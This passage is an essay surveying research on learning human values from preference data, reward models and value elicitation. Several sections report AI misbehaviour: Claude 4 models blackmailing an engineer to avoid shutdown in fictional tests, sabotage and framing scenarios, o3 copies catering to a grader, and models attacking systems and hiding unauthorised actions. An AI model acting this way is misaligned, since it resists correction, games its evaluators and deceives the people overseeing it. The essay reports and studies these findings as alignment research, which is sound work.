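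A critic of OpenAI's 2019 claim could say that there was never a single set of "human values" to extract. What a reward model learns depends on who the raters are, which replies they see and which voting rule the training happens to apply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) asks what it would mean to align a system to "the people" when their preferences differ.

Irving and Askell, however, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that "no learned model of human values will be universally applicable", and their definition of values takes differences between groups into account. They mostly discussed one person's values because even that problem was hard. On their view, a 60–40 split over the blunt reply is itself a fact about human values worth learning.

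Irving and Askell have the stronger argument here, but only where the data preserves the disagreement. Community Alignment can show that people disagreed about a reply, whether the same people disagreed about similar replies, and what reasons they gave. A single reward model trained on the same choices loses most of that information. Disagreement therefore weakens the claim that a chatbot contains human values more than it weakens the claim that people's reactions to chatbots can reveal them.

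Even a good record of disagreement needs interpretation, because two groups with the same values could disagree about the blunt reply if they believe different things about the owner's situation.

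## Do chatbots learn values from feedback or from the text they read first?

Premise 5 of the 2019 argument was that a model trained on people's judgements recovers the information in them and extends it to new cases. But a chatbot learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people should behave, before any rater sees its replies. If it gives a sensible answer in a case that no rater has judged, the answer may come more from that writing than from the raters' judgements.

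### How much can raters pass on?

Information theory gives a rough limit on how much information feedback can carry. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking the best of four replies answers at most two such questions, so each pick carries at most 2 bits. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 picks for each type of text they trained a model to summarise. Those picks carry at most 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of about 2,500 words.

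The real figure is lower, because raters make mistakes. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons between two replies. Suppose that each comparison has a shared verdict, equally likely to favour either reply, and that each rater independently matches it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both match the verdict or both miss it:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

This makes $p$ about 0.84. The information that one choice carries about the shared verdict is then

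$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

A million choices like this would carry 45 kilobytes of information. In 2019, when raters each picked one of four summaries of a Reddit post, two raters agreed only 46% of the time. If a rater who doesn't pick the consensus summary is equally likely to pick any of the other three, the same method gives about 0.5 bits per pick, or less than 4 kilobytes for all 60,000 picks.

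Even that calculation may overstate how much raters conveyed about their values. If they all favour summaries with copied sentences because copying is easy to check, it counts that shortcut as their shared judgment. It also leaves out the text of the posts and summaries, which the reward model processes too, but the raters didn't write that text.

OpenAI built the 2019 models on GPT-2, which it had trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text, more than 2.5 million times the 15-kilobyte upper limit for the raters' picks. File sizes exaggerate the difference, because English is so predictable that each character carries roughly one bit of information instead of eight, and most web pages have little to do with values. But even if only one character in a thousand bears on what people approve of, the text would still hold about 40 million bits on the subject, over 300 times the limit for the picks.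 Newer models learn from far more text than GPT-2 did. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) say that pretraining data exceeds preference data "by many orders of magnitude".

### Choosing among concepts the model already has

A short message can convey a lot if the recipient already knows most of what it refers to. A library shelf mark of perhaps a dozen characters can identify a whole book. Similarly, about 20 bits are enough to single out one of a million equally likely concepts. At 0.36 bits each, 56 comparisons could provide that much information if each ruled out as many concepts as possible.

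Stiennon and colleagues relied on this, reasoning that a reward model copied from a language model should contain everything the language model had learned. The 2019 experiments on writing style suggest that this works. The 5,000 picks for cheerful writing carried at most 10,000 bits of information, a little over a kilobyte. That is too little to explain how to write cheerfully in English to someone who doesn't know the language, yet raters preferred the trained model's writing by a wide margin. The model must have learned what cheerful writing is like from web pages, and the raters' picks mostly trained it to write that way.

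So the small number of bits doesn't refute premise 5, but it changes what the premise can mean. Raters select a concept the model learned from text, and that concept mostly determines how the model behaves in new cases. Suppose a model has learned a good concept of honesty from text, and training on frank replies about business plans selects it. The model might then also be honest about a wedding speech, though no rater judged one.

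However many choices people make, those choices may also fit a similar concept, such as "what a conscientious contractor would approve of". The model may then learn the wrong concept, as seems to have happened in the o3 experiments, where later copies of the model increasingly followed the grader's wishes.

### Love and freedom

If a reward model gets its concepts from the language model it is built on, it may get that model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues tested this with ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each reward model's score for every token in its vocabulary. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model of each kind. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based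 one to variations of "Freedom".

To test this more broadly, the researchers took 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern a person's own goals and abilities, such as "success" and "skills". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to questions about the greatest thing than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

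The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families gave high scores to communion words, which made up an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 for the Llama-based ones. The Llama-based models also averaged 2.33 agency words in their top ten, while the Gemma-based models had none.

The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves, including versions that had been through pretraining only. They also compared the two families by running the mathematics of feedback training in reverse. Since ideal feedback training multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, any two models imply a reward that would turn the first into the second:

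$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the question, so it doesn't affect the order of the replies. The unadjusted formula gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers gave more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to choose. When they compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

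Christian and colleagues tested whether enough feedback could remove the difference by training their own reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data left a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

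The paper concludes that preference data can't readily overcome these leanings, a somewhat stronger claim than its result at 106,000 comparisons supports. The reward models in the training experiments were small, and the training adjusted only a limited set of added parameters, which may have made old leanings harder to shift. Preference data also rarely includes questions about the greatest thing ever, so the leanings may have survived partly because few comparisons were relevant to them.

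That last possibility is a problem for premise 5, which is about extending judgements to cases raters haven't covered. When two reward models learn from the same choices but one favours love and the other favours freedom, the difference can't have come from the raters. It presumably reflects the values of the people who wrote the text each company collected, but Christian and colleagues didn't trace it to particular texts.

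### The dispute over Barnett's post

A chatbot may learn most of what it knows about values from text. Matthew Barnett thought this knowledge was a bigger achievement than many AI safety researchers had admitted. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI.

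Yudkowsky and Soares both illustrated the idea that people want far more than they manage to say. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true but she dies. Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

Barnett observed that GPT-4, unlike the broom, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He distinguished an AI that merely understands human values, and might lie about them or stay silent, from one that people can ask whether an outcome is good. The second kind provides a usable "human value function", roughly as reliable as an average person's judgement. He argued that MIRI had described such a function as hard to obtain, so its researchers should now think alignment is somewhat easier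 than they had thought. He said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's argument had always been about a machine's preferences, not its predictions. In his view, it is straightforward in theory to make a system good at predicting things, including what a person will "thumbs-up or thumbs-down", but hard to shape its preferences. He thinks the complexity of people's wishes makes this harder because there is more to get right.

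One commenter restated the disagreement in terms of bits, and Barnett accepted the summary. If human values are complex, a developer would need many bits to specify them, but once GPT exists, the very short program "now call GPT and ask it what's good" is enough. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system making the decision.

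Another comment argued more carefully that what matters is how complex a goal is given everything the model already represents about the world. A good model of the world may make "do what these people value" simple to specify, but it also makes "do whatever scores well" simple to specify, and training could produce either goal. The argument about selecting concepts has the same weakness.

The commenters also disagreed about whether anyone could tell predicting values from having them. One asked what evidence about a model's inner workings would justify saying that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences. Vojta Kovarik replied that current models do care about people's preferences, but that the test is whether they do so robustly. They would have to generalise correctly, instead of just maximising approval, and keep doing so when someone runs them for a long time or optimises them much harder.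 Kovarik said it would be a reason for optimism if nobody could trick language models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters.

A year later Barnett hadn't changed his mind, though he regretted his careless wording. He restated his main point as a claim about behaviour, that language models generally carry out instructions as the user intended and don't follow a literal reading to a disastrous extreme.

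Barnett's half of the argument is more useful for OpenAI's 2019 claim, because extracting information about values requires only that a machine can report it. But GPT-4 is an awkward example, because Barnett gave only his impression of its moral judgement, and the model had been through feedback training as well as pretraining. A cleaner test would compare people's verdicts on dilemmas that had never appeared online with a model's predictions, both before and after feedback training.

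Feedback probably does more to make a model use what it knows about values than to teach it about them, because a model that has only been pretrained may have learned plenty about honest advice and still not answer the café owner.

### Knowing better and doing otherwise

Anthropic's researchers have documented models that stated a moral consideration correctly and then acted against it. In fictional tests, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that had found out about an affair. The model wrote that using the information "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead on the grounds that a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. A model's written reasoning may not be what causes its actions, but this model clearly had the concept of blackmail.

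Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its data on good behaviour came from ordinary feedback training on chats, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. They think the model treated the unfamiliar test as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

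They then tried several ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved across three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
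| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the second row, an AI judge had removed every example in which the AI misbehaved. The researchers also tried selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for feedback training, but this gave worse results. They believe the reward model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in this setting. This is the study's most direct evidence on premise 5, because a reward model that was good enough for training a chatbot on conversations was a bad guide when the chatbot had to act.

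The advice data worked much better, even though it contained only conversations and the user was the one facing the dilemma. It also improved behaviour on a broader audit, which training on test-like dilemmas did not. The quality of the explanations seems to have been decisive. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the company's constitution more closely. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

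This fits the idea that training selects among concepts a model already has, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the text that improved it. It also supports premise 3, that reasons convey more than choices do. But the reasons came from Claude and a document Anthropic's staff had drafted, not from raters explaining their choices.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed what a model read before it learned to chat. They trained it on invented documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Few of these texts resembled the tests. With a large, carefully built collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The text a model reads can evidently shape how it behaves as well as what it knows, so Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences looks less sharp in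 practice.

Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned what Claude was supposed to believe without fully adopting those beliefs. The researchers, who were testing their own company's methods, add that they don't fully understand why the methods work and can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

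### How far does good behaviour spread?

People at Anthropic differ in how encouraging they find this. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025). He found it a close call whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what a median human would want after the same reflection, but he remains very worried about future models.

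Lindsey (2026) is less positive about the training itself and writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, because they highlighted the techniques that generalized surprisingly well, and their first attempt barely worked on dilemmas very similar to the training examples. Since then, according to Lindsey, Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

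Finding out why a model took an action is becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who read what it writes may miss what led to an action. Lindsey's team is therefore developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

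## Can people read values out of preference data?

A reward model produces scores for the frank and the flattering café replies, but no explanation of why the scores differ. Anyone who wants to learn about values from preference data has to turn thousands of choices into readable statements, such as "these raters dislike hedging". Some researchers use a program to find patterns and name them afterwards, while others start with a list of values and check the data against it.

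### From differences to named features

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. The researchers analysed seven collections of preference data, after removing questions with a correct answer, such as coding problems. Their method works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one reply's list from the other's leaves a record of how the two differ.
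2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these records from 32 features, using about four of them for each pair. With so few available, each feature has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one reply using emojis.
3. The features start out without names. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the replies. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature better than chance would explain.
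4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning.

For one feature, the regression has the form

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

where $z$ measures how much more reply A shows the feature than reply B does, $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers fitted to the choices. Including length stops the method from crediting a feature with wins that came from longer replies. If $\beta$ is 0.5, raising $z$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of A winning by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, which turns an even contest into a 62% chance.

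The first three steps find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between replies on which raters could base a choice. Only the fourth step uses the raters' actual choices. It finds expressed preferences, the features that predict which reply raters chose.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations guided by their values, but the two datasets can measure different things because the replies people compared varied in different ways. PRISM's replies differed mostly in tone and in whether the chatbot engaged with subjects like abortion at all. Community Alignment deliberately varied its replies, and they differed more in content, such as whether they offered practical steps or advice about mindset. A developer could check how replies differ before paying any raters.

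The features capture a good part of what is predictable about the choices. The named features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, and an AI judge found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of responses. The judge was lenient, though, since it also matched 33.3% of explanations to at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features.

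### Jokes on Reddit and refusals on LMArena

Some of the features had large effects on which reply won, after the researchers allowed for length:

| Collection | The reply… | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's early data | expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 |
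| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises practical steps | +17 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

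Movva and colleagues compared the collections directly by having a language model mark the same features in 10,000 comparisons from each. Flippant jokes made people more likely to prefer a reply on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to in Anthropic's early data. An informal tone raised a reply's chances on LMArena, but in PRISM it lowered them more than any other feature in this comparison.

The Reddit and PRISM collections differ in their people, questions, replies and way of choosing, so comparing them can't show which of these explains the contrast in humour. It therefore doesn't show that Reddit users value humour and PRISM's participants don't. The Reddit collection consists of comments that people wrote for other people, with upvotes as the choices, and many readers go there to be amused. PRISM's participants were talking to a chatbot, often about religion or abortion. The same person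 could easily upvote a joke on Reddit and mark it down in PRISM. A liking for jokes is also probably a taste rather than a value, and one that depends heavily on the occasion.

Refusals are harder to classify. LMArena's voters write their own requests, so they get nothing from a reply that refuses. The researchers read examples and found that chatbots correctly refused toxic requests, but voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply. Some voters may believe that adults should decide for themselves what to read, which would be a value. Others may have been testing the chatbot or may have just wanted the story they had asked for. In Anthropic's early data, raters favoured refusing violent or illegal requests, but that project had asked some of them to judge harmlessness. Having the same people judge requests they hadn't written would help to separate the effect of the setting from their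 values.

The sustainability result is the clearest example of why a feature's name shouldn't be read as a value. Three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so a dislike of environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked, so raters apparently disliked replies that strayed from the question. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to give lower scores to replies that mention sustainability, even when it is relevant.

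Community Alignment's raters differed most on formatting. Most preferred bulleted lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. That is useful to know when designing a chatbot, but few people would call a preference about formatting a value.

Developers can also use the features to change the data. The researchers reversed voters' choices in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and the model's other abilities didn't suffer. The safety gain came from reversing what those voters chose, so the new reward model no longer represents their choices.

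*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds similar features into the reward model itself, so people can see what contributed to a score. One feature responded to text about privacy and respectful communication. A language model wrote the feature descriptions here too, so they carry the same risk as the label "sustainability".

### Principles that reproduce the choices

Findeis and colleagues introduced inverse constitutional AI, which reverses the practice of judging replies by written principles. A language model reads pairs of replies along with the raters' choices and proposes principles that might explain the choices, such as "select the reply that gives specific advice". The method merges similar proposals, tests them on the data and keeps a short list. Another model then uses the list to pick between the replies without seeing the raters' choices. A better list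 lets the model reproduce more of those choices.

Inverse constitutional AI produces a result that is easy to read and that anyone can dispute. But Movva and colleagues found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences with their own method. Inverse constitutional AI missed some important ones, including LMArena voters' preference for unsafe replies. It also doesn't examine what the data could have measured.

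A more basic weakness is that a principle can match raters' choices without being the reason for them. If raters prefer the frank café reply and others like it, "select the more honest reply" and "select the reply that mentions numbers" might both match every choice, because frank replies about business plans tend to contain figures. A language model asked for principles may well propose the one about honesty because it sounds more like a principle.

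### Starting with a list of values

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew the value categories in *Value Imprint* from philosophy rather than from the data. They searched nine journals for papers on human values and sorted what they found into seven broad groups. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's early data with one value each. On a shared set of 200 examples, their agreement was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

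Information seeking made up 37.0% of the labels, and wisdom and knowledge another 30.8%. Well-being and peace made up 5.9%, and justice, human rights and animal rights only 3.1%. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, which was about 80% accurate, and applied it to three complete collections. People who checked 500 of its results judged 84% to be correct. Always guessing "information seeking" would have been right about 37% of the time, so the classifier had learned to apply the categories.

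The overall share of texts in each category does not show what raters preferred, because Obi and colleagues classified the rejected replies as well as the chosen ones. The classifier labelled 338,704 texts from Anthropic's collection, exactly two for each comparison, so the shares would have been the same if every rater had picked the other reply. From a second collection, WebGPT, the researchers took the first answer in each comparison, whether or not raters had preferred it.

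The shares therefore show what the conversations were about. Information seeking comes first because people often ask chatbots for information, but someone who asks for a recipe hasn't ranked knowledge above justice. The taxonomy also determines what the method can find. With separate categories for honesty and kindness, labellers could have distinguished the two café replies, but with this taxonomy they might put both under knowledge. High agreement between the labellers shows that they applied the taxonomy in the same way, not that it fits what raters care about.

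*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did take the choices into account. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in Anthropic's early data for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets that the developers meant the reward model to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoilers" that it might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the scores given by two versions of a public reward model, one of which had also been trained on Anthropic's data.

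Before that training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text with otherwise similar features. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the data did teach the reward model something its developers intended.

The trained version of the reward model agreed with the raters' choices 74% of the time, up from 57%. In the other 26% of comparisons, it preferred the reply that the rater had rejected, including 8% where the earlier version had agreed with the rater. GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward model in these cases. It agreed with the raters in only 34% of the comparisons where both versions of the reward model had disagreed with them, compared with 86% where both versions had agreed with them.

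Revel and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to noisy or ambiguous choices. They may be right, but the raters could also have been responding to something that neither model detected. The method can't independently determine which explanation is correct, because GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels. The researchers also decided what counts as a target and what counts as a spoiler. Only helpfulness and harmlessness are targets, so protecting someone's privacy counts as a spoiler, although many people would call it a value.

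### One verdict from several scores

Some preference data loses detail before developers train on it. UltraFeedback, a popular open collection, has separate scores from GPT-4 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Developers often train on a simplified version that records only which of two replies was better overall.

Suppose the flattering café reply scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and the frank one scores 3 and 5. With equal weights, the frank reply wins 8 to 7. If helpfulness counts double, the flattering reply wins 12 to 11. The weights express a judgement about what matters, but the simplified record shows only which reply won.

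*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper, tested whether the simplified verdicts hide a judgement of this kind. It rescored 500 random pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with UltraFeedback's verdicts 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly but significantly less than chance. The paper concludes that the verdicts reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

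The gap shows that "better" in this collection doesn't mean "safer". It is weaker evidence that the verdicts regularly sacrifice safety, because safety is hardly relevant to many ordinary requests, and on those a safety scorer would match any verdict about half the time. Pairs in which the safer reply is clearly less helpful would be a better test. Even a clear result would reveal little about what people value, though, because GPT-4 gave the original scores.

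### Public rankings and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI used people's choices to revise its written rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All of them could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

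Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Three replies reflected different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants also gave reasons and rated written criteria for a good reply. They didn't read the Model Spec.

The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. They disagreed more about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may somewhat overstate how well the Model Spec itself matches participants' preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted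 the rules.

The researchers tried turning disagreements into proposals both with an automated process and by reading the responses themselves. A researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated process missed. But people can't read enough responses to consult a much larger public this way.

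The company then reviewed the proposals internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, one adopted change clarified the rule on political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows content about any politician, party or campaign if it is written for a broad or unspecified audience. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.

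OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable support. Many participants favoured letting the chatbot tailor political content to particular audiences, but the company thought the risk of large-scale individual targeting was too great. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still forbid individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them first. A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI put this off pending more research and product work.

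OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version published two months later, still barred the chatbot from writing erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts, though the company was exploring how to allow it for adults. It also covered indirect expressions of suicidal intent and allowed criticism of pseudoscience such as conversion therapy. Both points resemble participants' concerns, but OpenAI may have included them for other reasons.

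In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence while the company kept the authority. That was partly reasonable, because participants had judged each reply separately, without considering children's safety or the effects of political targeting on a whole electorate. Their rankings showed what they preferred in those cases, which they might not have stood by after weighing the consequences. But OpenAI didn't go back to ask participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant.

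The study's written criteria come closer to showing people's reasons. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests in *CoVal*. Participants rated criteria from −10, for something the chatbot should avoid, to +10. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the reply should leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was that it should include Islamic context. A ranking of four replies would be unlikely to reveal that disagreement.

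The researchers tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the requests, with 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. Individuals preferred the reply that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria predicted the group's combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly. The test was demanding because two of the three replies to each request were rewrites of the third. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each request, usually of four compatible criteria. It predicted choices about as well as the full list, but it often reflects the dominant views among participants because it leaves out conflicting criteria.

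## Does asking people about their values directly work better?

Written criteria reveal more of people's reasons than rankings do, and a conversation might reveal even more. If a rater picks the flattering café reply, an interviewer could ask her why. Premise 3 of the 2019 argument relied on this kind of exchange, which ordinary feedback training does not include.

Language models can now hold these conversations cheaply, so some researchers treat the conversation itself as the evidence.

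### A month of small talk

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a model could work out people's values from casual chat. For about a month, 20 people talked to Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to act like a good friend, without mentioning values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics from rodeos to exam stress.

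They also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory divides what people care about into 19 values, such as achievement and tradition. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes what matters to someone, for example being wealthy, and participants rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

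A language model then read each person's chats and answered the 57 items on their behalf. It gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The correlation between the model's value scores and the participants' was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

The 63.6% is less impressive than it sounds. Two sets of completely random answers would come within one point of each other 44% of the time, and real answers cluster, which makes near misses easier. Results for single values show the problem. In the last column, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

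| Value | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction in thought, the model was usually close but couldn't predict which answers would be higher or lower. Most participants presumably said they liked to think for themselves, so a high guess was nearly always close. The questionnaire may also be part of the problem, because people's answers to its three items on this value barely correlated.

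The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues think this tendency probably came from its training data. The chatbots that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way. If a model fills gaps in a conversation with its own leanings, it will attribute some of them to the person.

The model also treated a person's failure to mention a value as evidence that it mattered less to them. One man gave 5 to the importance of a secure and stable country, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Another man gave 5 to being wealthy, but the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. He said this felt "super forced."

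### Convinced or accurately described?

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues distinguish this opinion of AI from how well the model had described the participants.

Two blind tests give better evidence of accuracy. In one, a model answered five questions in each participant's voice, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each of four versions sounded like them. The version that drew on a month of their chats scored 77, only slightly higher than the 73 for the version that used only their 19 questionnaire scores. A version with random values scored 51, and one designed to be their opposite scored 35. Writing style may explain part of the chat version's small advantage, because the ratings mixed tone with content and the chats gave the model a better idea of how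 each person wrote.

In the other test, participants compared a chart of their questionnaire scores with a chart of the model's estimates, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire represented them better.

After the blind tests, participants could read the model's reasons for each of its 57 answers, and some changed their minds. The man who had given 5 to a secure country read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about it, and replied, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that a fluent explanation had led him to doubt a value he held. A woman who had given 5 to caring for nature decided that the model's 2 was fair because she did little about it, though a person can value something and still neglect it.

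Sometimes the model was right to disagree with participants' questionnaire answers. One participant found that she had misread some questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale. So neither the questionnaire nor a participant's agreement with the model can establish whether the model was correct. The sample was also small and young, with an average age of 23, and the researchers recruited participants through people they knew.

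### Asking for reasons

In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2022) argue for asking people openly about their values. They focus on apps that help people change their habits. Suppose a man starts to ignore his exercise reminders. An app that learns from behaviour might conclude that he no longer cares about exercise. If the app asked him, he could say that he still wants to exercise but is bored with the schedule and would like to add swimming.

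Chen and colleagues argue that behaviour is a particularly poor guide for an app that people use to stop doing what they currently do. People can also state a goal or value that would be hard to infer from data, and the app can explain its advice in the same terms. They explored the idea with focus groups, which can show what people want from these conversations but not whether an app would learn the right values.

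In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model question each person for about five minutes, either with open questions or by asking about borderline cases it invented. The model then used the answers to predict the person's judgements on new cases, such as when it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The answers often helped it more than instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. A questioner can bring up difficult cases that people writing instructions would have to think of themselves.

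Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, added a stage designed to make people reflect. They asked 21 people to teach a system what "respectful" behaviour meant in a simple farming game. Four characters each own an orchard on a grid, and one of them moves around picking apples and sometimes rubbish. The conversation had four steps:

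1. The system chose a varied handful of recorded episodes from more than 1,000, and the person explained in a few sentences whether the character had behaved respectfully in each one.
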